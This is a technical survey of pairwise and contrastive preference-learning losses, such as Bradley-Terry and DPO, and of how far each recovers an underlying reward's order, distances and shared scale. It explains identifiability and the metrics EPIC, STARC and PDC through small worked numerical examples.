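# Pairwise and Contrastive Losses in Preference Learning: Which Recover the Underlying Reward

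## Preference data and the two kinds of loss

Preference learning trains machine-learning systems on choices between alternatives rather than on numerical scores or example answers. For language models, the basic record is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. Developers use these pairs to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Most of the theory assumes that each choice depends on a hidden reward r(x, y), a number that measures how good response y is to prompt x. Training adjusts a model to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Depending on the loss, training may bring the model closer to the underlying reward or may only help it predict more labels correctly.

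### Collecting preference pairs

The method in its present form dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. The team chose comparisons over scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and because comparisons proved just as useful for learning what people wanted.

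OpenAI applied the same idea to text on a larger scale with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors produced the labels, and the reward-model data covered some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second labeler would have reversed roughly one label in four.

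Labelers often record how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only the winner and the loser. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be a good answer, since the label records only which response was better and both may be wrong.

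Many preference labels no longer come from people. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists human-labelled datasets such as HH-RLHF, with 170,000 chats, alongside UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4. In mathematics, a developer can make a preference pair from a correct answer and an incorrect one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating human labels as ground truth, since reasonable annotators disagree and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The "true" reward is therefore the one assumed to underlie people's choices, and it may differ from correctness.

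### From pairs to a trained model

Developers use the pairs in one of two ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that already follows instructions and fit a separate, explicit reward model to the pairs. This model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The language model then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, called the reference model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what it was fitted on.

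The newer way is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the RLHF objective to derive a formula that scores a response using the language model's own probabilities. This score, the implicit reward, is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the reference model's. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO, and judges that it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

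### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Both routes normally share one assumption about where labels come from, the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference in reward inside the brackets is the margin. When the margin is zero, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response. As it grows, the probability that the labeler picks the higher-reward response approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

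The formula only approximates how people choose. Under it, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the margin grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. At a margin of 3, this lowers the probability of choosing the better response from 0.953 to about 0.907.

To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this amounts to minimizing

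−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with a natural logarithm, averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.049. At 1 point above it is 0.313, at 1 point below 1.313, and at 3 points below 3.049, values that also appear in a table in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

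Training lowers the loss in many small gradient steps. For a single pair, one step raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite label. That probability is 0.047 when the preferred response is 3 points ahead, so the scores barely move. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.953 when the preferred response is 3 points behind. Because one network produces all the scores, the step also changes the scores of responses outside the pair.

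A DPO step has the same form but acts on the language model's probabilities. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is weighted more heavily the more wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Many authors call these losses contrastive. Lambert uses the word for the Bradley-Terry loss, and Gao and colleagues classify DPO as "pair-wise contrast". Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use "contrastive" for training on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. The usage is reasonable because each of these losses compares a better response with a worse one.

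The word "contrastive" was used earlier in representation learning, where a network learns useful descriptions of its inputs by comparing samples, as *CLARIFY* (2025) summarizes it. The best-known contrastive loss in that field, InfoNCE, scores one matching item against many non-matching items at once. Preference learning and representation learning are mathematically related. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies the case in which preferred responses come from one distribution, p₊, and rejected ones independently from another, p₋. The Bradley-Terry score is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), up to a constant, and the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a relative of InfoNCE.

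Calling both DPO and InfoNCE "contrastive" hides the difference that matters for recovering a reward, which is how many responses each training example links. In a within-pair loss, such as Bradley-Terry or DPO, the loss on each example depends only on the margin between two responses to the same prompt. From here on, "contrastive" means a loss that links more than the two responses of one pair.

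Researchers have built such links in three ways. The first is to compare many candidates at once, as in the K-wise loss that Lambert describes, which gives a probability to a labeler's entire ranking of K responses. The second is to compare responses across prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) also compares preferred responses with rejected responses to different but related prompts. The third is to rank whole comparisons by preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this using clues such as how quickly the labeler answered.

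These methods often change the data along with the loss, but either can be changed without the other. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at a time, but the training loss averaged the Bradley-Terry loss over all the resulting pairs, so it was still a within-pair loss, with richer data. The within-pair loss for Llama 2, Meta's language model, also used preference strength. According to Lambert, Meta subtracted a number m for the strength of the preference, giving −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m), and dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. So when a contrastive loss beats the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the gain may come from the form of the loss or from information that the plain loss never received. An experiment can distinguish these causes only if it gives both losses the same information.

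Some developers have a numerical score for every response but still convert the scores into pairs for training. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews the results and finds them inconsistent. Training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ordering of speech recordings by quality, but on Atari games neither pairs nor scores were consistently better.

### Five responses to two prompts

A small example makes the difference between the losses concrete. Prompt 1 has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 3, 1 and 0. Prompt 2 has two responses, d and e, with true rewards 6 and 5. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the possible comparisons within each prompt look like this:

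| Comparison | True margin | Probability that the labeler picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 0.881 |
| b over c | 1 | 0.731 |
| a over c | 3 | 0.953 |
| d over e | 1 | 0.731 |

Of 1,000 labelers who compare b with c, about 731 choose b and 269 choose c. The losses differ in what they take from the five responses:

| Loss | What enters the loss |
|---|---|
| Within-pair (Bradley-Terry, DPO) | The four comparisons above, each on its own |
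| Many candidates | The ranking a, b, c as a single event; d and e remain an ordinary pair |
| Different prompts | Also pairs such as a against e, or d against b |
| Comparisons ranked by strength | The order of the comparisons: a over c, then a over b, then b over c |

The K-wise loss treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler first picks *a* out of all three responses, with probability e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.844, and then picks *b* over *c*, with probability 0.731. The whole ranking therefore has probability 0.844 × 0.731 = 0.617. Prompt 2 has only two responses, so its K-wise loss equals its Bradley-Terry loss.

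No labeler compared the two responses in a pair that crosses prompts, such as a and e. The method counts a as preferred because it beat b or c, and e as rejected because it lost to d, even though the true reward of e is 5 and that of a is 3. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, gives the full loss, which pairs every preferred response in a batch with every rejected one and weights each pair by the similarity of the prompts.

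Ranking comparisons by strength of preference requires information beyond the labels. With one label per pair, "a beat c" and "b beat c" are recorded in the same way, although the first margin is three times the second. Response times or agreement among annotators may distinguish them. In the example, b over c and d over e have the same margin, so an accurate signal of strength would rank them equally even though they belong to different prompts.

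The usual test of a reward model is pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it orders correctly. If the four comparisons occur equally often, even the true rewards would match only 82.4% of the labels, because the labels are noisy. Suppose one model scores a, b and c at 3, 0.9 and 1, and d and e at 6 and 5. It misorders b and c and matches 70.8% of the labels. A second model scores a, b and c at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and d and e at 0.2 and 0.1. It orders every pair correctly and matches 82.4%, but three of its four margins are further from the true margins than the first model's are. Its probabilities would also be poor, since they are all close to one half, but accuracy does not measure that. These scores are invented, so they do not show whether a real loss, on real data, can predict labels better without coming closer to the reward.

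## What counts as recovering a reward, and how it is measured

How closely a learned reward needs to match the true one depends on the use. The loosest useful match, called ordinal recovery, ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. A closer match, called cardinal recovery, also gets the differences in reward between those responses right. The closest match also puts responses to different prompts on one shared scale.

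### Order, distances and a shared scale

Each level of recovery survives certain changes to the reward and fails under others:

| Level | Changes that leave it intact | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Order within a prompt | Any increasing transformation, which may differ from prompt to prompt | Picking the best of n answers |
| Distances within a prompt | Multiplying all rewards by one positive number and adding a prompt offset (a separate constant for each prompt) | Weighing risks; training with a KL penalty |
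| Scale shared by all prompts | Multiplying all rewards by one positive number and adding one constant | Filtering data across prompts |

In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n answers, scores them and returns the top one. In the earlier example, prompt 1 has responses a, b and c with true rewards 3, 1 and 0. Any scores that rank response a highest lead to the same choice.

Weighing risks requires knowing how far apart the rewards are, not only their order. Suppose a system can either return b for certain or take a gamble that returns a or c with equal probability. Under the true rewards, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and b is worth 1, so the gamble is better. Scores of 1.1, 1 and 0 for a, b and c preserve the order, but they make the gamble worth only 0.55 on average, so b appears better.

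Distances also matter in RLHF because of its penalty for moving away from the reference model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far apart the two models are. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy (the language model's probabilities for its responses) that is optimal under this penalty:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Take β = 1 and a reference model that gives a, b and c equal probability. With the true rewards, the optimal policy produces them with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With scores of 1.1, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. No other β repairs this, since β stretches or shrinks all the distances together. For the same reason, a developer who tunes β can undo a common rescaling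 of the rewards. A rescaling that differed between prompts would need a different β for each prompt.

Filtering a dataset means comparing responses to different prompts. The two best of the five responses in the example are d and e, with rewards 6 and 5. If a model adds 10 to every score for prompt 1, its top two become a and b, although every distance within a prompt is still correct. Keeping a fixed share of the responses doesn't quite require the full scale, because applying the same increasing transformation to all the scores leaves the selected set unchanged, as *Poolwise* points out (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026). A developer needs the full scale to compare averages, for example when deciding which of two filtered datasets is better.

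### Why a prompt offset goes unnoticed

Within-pair losses cannot reach the shared scale, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c can be any function of the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) − r(x, y_l) − c(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The margin is unchanged, so r and r′ have the same within-pair loss on every possible example, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. They also have the same pair accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin.

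The argument covers DPO as well. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ by a function of the prompt as equivalent. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. A prompt offset is therefore harmless in that kind of training, and earlier RLHF work fixed it by convention, shifting rewards to an average of zero.

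The gap is also visible if we draw each response as a point and each comparison as a line. Kaufmann and colleagues recall a classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the Bradley-Terry model determines the scores up to one constant if the comparisons connect all the items well enough. In the example, comparisons connect a, b and c with one another, and d with e, but none connects the two groups, so each group has its own constant. The same happens on a larger scale if labelers compare poems only with poems and code only with code.

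A trained reward model still outputs some offset for every prompt. Because the labels do not constrain this offset, it depends on the network's starting point and how the network generalizes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a loss that fits scores to numerical ratings by squared error does respond to a prompt offset. But that loss uses ratings, which measure how good a response is without reference to any other response.

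### What unlimited data leave open

A quantity is partially identifiable when several values of it would fit even unlimited data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under several kinds of data. The paper describes a data source as a function f from the reward to the data, and a use as a function g from the reward to a result, such as a choice of answer. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data can distinguish the rewards R₁ and R₂. The data are good enough for the use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). By this test, within-prompt comparisons are good enough for picking the best of n answers but not for filtering across prompts.

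If the data can't distinguish between two rewards, neither can anything computed from the data, including the result of minimizing a loss. A different loss can change which of the rewards that fit the data equally well training produces, but only further information can rule any of them out. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source distinguishes between some rewards that the other does not.

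One of their results is that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. In the example, 731 of 1,000 labelers prefer b to c, and log(731/269) is 1.00, the true margin. For a against b, the split is 881 to 119, and log(881/119) is 2.00. If labelers never made mistakes, both splits would be 1,000 to 0, and the data would show only the order. Because the frequency of errors depends on the margin, it can be used to estimate the margin.

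This requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and every pair to have many labels, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a model able to fit each of these single labels perfectly could keep lowering its loss by pushing the margins toward infinity. In practice, the network is smooth, so it scores similar responses similarly, which helps keep the margins finite.

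Questions about gambles can also reveal the distances between rewards. If labelers choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c, their answers depend on how far apart the three rewards are, even when nobody makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such gambles determine the total reward of each course of action up to one positive rescaling and one constant. A single constant is enough because their setting allows comparisons between courses of action with different starting points. In a preference pair, the prompt is the equivalent of a starting point and both responses share it, so gambles within prompts would still leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

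### Measures of order

Pair accuracy tests only the order of responses. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports two other measures that also depend only on order. For best-of-N accuracy, the reward model scores one preferred and three rejected responses, and succeeds only if it scores the preferred one highest. Random scoring would succeed a quarter of the time. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which three paraphrases of a prompt lead to the same ranking. A model can give the same wrong ranking for every paraphrase, so this measures stability more than recovery of the reward.

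Rank correlation compares two complete rankings. Kendall's version subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Without ties, it equals one less than twice the pair accuracy, so within one prompt it gives the same information as pair accuracy.

Correlations are harder to interpret when they pool responses to many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model that scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help choose among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring response captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. Coarse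 scores made selection harder, since 67% of the pairwise comparisons were ties.

### Measures of distance

Calibration error compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often labelers actually choose each response. Since these probabilities depend on the margins, calibration error tests distances in absolute units. A reward model that doubles every true reward has all the relative distances right but is overconfident. It gives b a 0.881 chance of beating c when the true chance is 0.731. With one label per pair, evaluators cannot observe the true probability for any single pair, so they group pairs with similar predictions and compare averages. A model can pass that test even if its margins are too large in some pairs and too small in others.

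Reinforcement-learning researchers have built measures that compare two reward functions directly. Previously, they usually trained a policy on the learned reward and watched how it behaved, which can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Suppose a user ranks three destinations A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

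Their alternative is a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps:

1. Remove from each reward function any potential shaping, a kind of added reward that depends on the agent's situation and never changes which policy is optimal.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of situations, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

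For single responses to prompts, a prompt offset is a case of potential shaping, and the first step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. The correlation then ignores any common rescaling, so EPIC compares the gaps between scores within each prompt without regard to their shared scale. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy loses by optimizing the learned reward. The guarantee weakens if the optimized policy often reaches situations that were rare in the comparison. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the first step requires scores for situations outside the learned reward's training data, where those scores are unreliable.

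Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance standardizes away the changes to a reward that never affect the ranking of policies, divides each reward by its overall size, and then measures the difference. Skalse and colleagues show that measuring the difference directly does not work, because a reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite ways. A STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. They prove that EPIC does neither under their broader definition of loss, which considers any pair of policies. On the version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite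 ranking. Almost all reward functions are about 0.5 from a given one, so 0.5 is a poor result.

Ranking policies takes more than the order of the responses' rewards, because a policy assigns probabilities to responses. Ranking all policies includes comparing one that always gives response b with one that gives a or c with equal probability, and that comparison depends on the size of the reward differences. For single-turn responses, the STARC distance between two rewards is zero only if they differ by at most a rescaling common to all prompts and an offset for each prompt, which is the second level in the table above.

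### Pearson Distance Correlation

EPIC and STARC give credit for the right order as well as for the right distances. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted a measure that would separate the two. Their Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) is

PDC = Corr(|r(X) − r(X′)|, |r̂(X) − r̂(X′)|),

where r is the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and X and X′ are two items drawn independently from the data. An item here is a prompt together with a response. The absolute values remove the direction of each preference and leave only the size of the gap.

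Kaufmann and colleagues list four properties:

- **Affine invariance:** multiplying either reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes nothing.
- **Distance sensitivity:** the PDC rises as the learned gaps come closer to a straight-line relationship with the true gaps.
- **Known baseline and scale:** it is 0 when the learned gaps are uncorrelated with the true ones and 1 when they are proportional to them.
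- **Ordinal independence:** two models with the same gaps have the same PDC, whatever order they put the items in, and the zero baseline does not depend on accuracy.

The scores 1.1, 1 and 0 show how far accuracy and distance can come apart. They put all three pairs in the right order. The true gaps for the pairs ab, bc and ac are 2, 1 and 3, and the learned gaps are 0.1, 1 and 1.1. The correlation between the two sets is 0.09. (Independent draws from only three responses would sometimes pair a response with itself. Counting those zero gaps would raise the figure to 0.60, but in a large dataset such draws hardly matter.)

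The measures give conflicting results for these scores and for three other ways of scoring the same responses. Calibration error here is the average difference between predicted and true probability.

| Scores for a, b, c | Pairs in true order | Calibration error | EPIC distance | PDC, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1, 0 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 6, 2, 0 (true rewards doubled) | 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
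| 2, 1, 0 (ranks only) | 100% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| −3, −1, 0 (true rewards reversed) | 0% | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The reversed scores have a perfect PDC but get every preference wrong, so the PDC is only useful alongside a measure of order, which is how Kaufmann and colleagues intend it to be used.

The ranks-only scores have a PDC of 0.87, even though they are evenly spaced and contain no information about distance beyond the order. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested the zero baseline, they simulated 1,000 items and shuffled the sizes of the predicted gaps from pair to pair. Gaps between real scores cannot vary so freely, because if b lies between a and c, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. A good ranking alone can therefore produce a high PDC. To show that a loss recovers preference strength, an experiment should compare its PDC with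 that of evenly spaced scores in the same order.

The choice of pairs matters just as much. Because the definition draws the two items independently, most pairs in a large dataset would combine responses to different prompts. Suppose a model scores the example's five responses correctly except for an offset of −5 on prompt 2, so that a, b and c get 3, 1 and 0, and d and e get 1 and 0. The PDC is 1 over the four within-prompt pairs but −0.46 over all ten pairs. No within-pair loss can distinguish this model from the true reward, so a low PDC over mixed pairs may reflect only an offset that the model could not have learned from the loss. Testing distances alone requires using only pairs that share a prompt. Testing the shared scale requires a separate measure, such as the one by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts and average those responses'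 independent ratings.

EPIC, STARC and the PDC all compare a learned reward with the true one, which is known only when researchers built it themselves, as in simulations. For human data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on the whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth to judge models trained on smaller parts. Gleave and colleagues make a similar proposal and add a guarantee: if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward in EPIC distance, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. But ε is hard to know. A Bradley-Terry stand-in has prompt offsets that its labels do not determine, and if people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, its distances are also wrong. Using it to compare losses could then favor the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which would tend to make the same errors.

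## What the pairwise logistic loss recovers

The Bradley-Terry loss can recover distances as well as order, because the frequency of labelers' errors depends on the margin. Let p be the share of labelers who prefer the first response of a pair. If a model gives that pair a margin of d, its average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)). The same calculation recovered the running example's true margins earlier. A model with the right order but the wrong margins could therefore still lower its loss.

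*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the classical guarantee for a finite set of items. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed and one score is held at zero, the scores that minimize the loss converge to the true rewards as labels accumulate.

The distances also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model: every response has a fixed reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference followed a normal distribution, the result would be Thurstone's 1927 model, which would turn the example's frequencies of 88%, 73% and 95% into margins of 1.18, 0.62 and 1.67, instead of 2, 1 and 3. These margins are inconsistent, because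 the first two add up to 1.80, not 1.67. A researcher with many labels for all three pairs could detect this mismatch and conclude that the noise isn't normal, but one label for each pair would not be enough.

### One label per pair

Zhu and colleagues show how a single label can badly distort the learned scores, using three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.73, the labeler prefers the first response in that one comparison, and the loss keeps falling as the first response's score margin over the third grows toward infinity. With probability 0.27, the labeler prefers the third response, the margin heads toward minus infinity, and a policy that chooses the highest-scoring response picks the third.

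This is compatible with the classical guarantee, which holds as the number of labels grows and the set of items stays the same. Preference datasets usually grow by adding new prompts, so each new pair still has one label. After each pass through the data, Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the hard labels with softer ones that draw on the model's predictions. This keeps rarely compared pairs from producing extreme margins, but it adds no information about what those margins should be.

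Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing language models. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A preference dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair.

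Reward models work despite this because they don't estimate each response's score separately. The network computes scores from a numerical representation of the text, so labels on similar responses partly substitute for repeated labels on the same one. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's margins converge to the true ones if the true reward varies smoothly with the representation, very lopsided comparisons are rare, and training comes close to the best possible fit.

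Even then, large margins are the hardest to estimate. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability changes the margin by about 0.05 for b over c but by about 0.25 for a over c. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

The network's representations also affect how much it learns from each pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyze a reward model whose last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the representation h. For that layer, the size of a training step is

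(1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where d is the current margin and h_w and h_l are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The first factor measures how wrong the model is. The second has nothing to do with the label. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, it learns less from the pair whose responses it represents as similar. Xie and colleagues found the smallest steps on reasoning problems, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by one line.

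Their remedy, NormBT, gives a pair less weight the farther apart its two representations are. They trained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on two sets of 80,000 pairs. The weights improved accuracy, including by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The labels were the same with and without the weights, so this gain comes from the form of the loss. But the weights do not change the margin at which any one pair's average loss is lowest, so with unlimited labels and a network able to fit every pair, the weighted and unweighted losses would recover the same reward.

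More detailed labels for the same pairs do not guarantee higher accuracy either. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to train on probabilities based on annotator agreement instead of binary labels, accuracy rose by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points on two tests, and neither gain was statistically significant.

### When a reward can fit the preferences

So far, a true reward has produced the labels. Pukdee and colleagues drop that assumption and start from the data, a distribution P over triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They define the conditional preference distribution as the probability that y wins, given that the data compare y with y′:

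ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

If b beats c 731 times and loses 269 times, ω is 0.731. Ten times as many wins and losses would give the same ω, because ω does not depend on how often a pair occurs.

A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities exactly if and only if each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

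for every pair in the data. The reward is then log h. In practical terms, the odds must multiply. In the example, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for a over b and 2.7 to 1 for b over c, so they must be about 20 to 1 for a over c. If labelers chose a over c at any other rate, no set of scores would fit all three pairs.

The condition always holds when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The probability of the triplet (x, y, y′) is then proportional to p₊(y|x) · p₋(y′|x). Dividing by the probability of the reversed triplet gives the required form, with h = p₊/p₋. The Bradley-Terry score is therefore log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any preferences a Bradley-Terry reward can represent, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preferences.

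The result shows that scores can fit the preference data perfectly without measuring quality. Suppose a developer takes every preferred response from a large language model and every rejected response from a small one, without checking which is better. The learned score is then the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so a response that the large model writes with probability 0.02 and the small one with probability 0.01 gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of its quality.

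Some datasets violate the condition because of how they are built. If an editor produces the preferred response by correcting the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit such data.

### When no reward fits

The loss still has a well-defined minimum when no reward fits the preferences. To find it, Pukdee and colleagues group the triplets by pair, putting the cases where y beat y′ together with those where y′ beat y. The average loss on a pair is then the cross-entropy between the data's probability ω and the model's probability σ(d). Cross-entropy equals the entropy of ω, which no model can change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from ω to σ(d). So

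average loss = constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ σ(d)),

where Z is another constant and each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compare it. Minimizing the loss thus finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the data's, a result known as a KL projection. If some reward fits exactly, the divergence can reach zero and the model recovers the correct probability for every compared pair.

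If no reward fits the preferences exactly, the recovered reward depends on which pairs the data contain. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 80% prefer c to a. When all three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest if the three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset leaves out the comparison of a with c, the loss is lowest when a scores 1.39 above b and b scores 1.39 above c. The model then scores a far above c, even though most labelers prefer c.

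Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on artificial data with a known target. They drew 16 random vectors, which served as both prompts and responses, and used a small neural network to assign each prompt-response pair a true score between −1 and 1. One dataset followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the other, they added cycles like the one above, balanced so that the closest Bradley-Terry reward stayed the same. They trained a network of the same design on each dataset, using five random seeds. The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from the target, and the probability error is the average absolute error in the preference probability.

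| Triplets | Reward error, Bradley-Terry data | Reward error, data with cycles | Probability error, Bradley-Terry data | Probability error, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors fall in both datasets, as the theory predicts. With cycles, the probability error is still 0.066 at the largest size, more than twice the error without cycles. More data bring the model closer to the projection, but the projection's probabilities are wrong.

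Recovery was slow even under favorable conditions. Using about a thousand times as many triplets reduced the reward error by a factor of only 2.5 to 3.5. There were only 1,920 possible comparisons, so the largest dataset averaged more than 60 labels for each. The experiment supports the claim that the loss recovers distances from repeated noisy labels, but it provides little evidence about datasets in which every pair is new.

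### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, a model orders a pair correctly if the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. Large true margins therefore make the order easier to learn. The size of the error depends on how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test, which Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. They define it as

λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

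where f and g are any two scoring functions the model could learn, and Δf and Δg are the margins they give to a pair. The formula looks for two functions that nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs. If labelers compare a with b but neither with c, two functions can agree on all the training data and give c completely different scores, so λ is zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error in the margins that is proportional to 1/λ and shrinks as the dataset grows.

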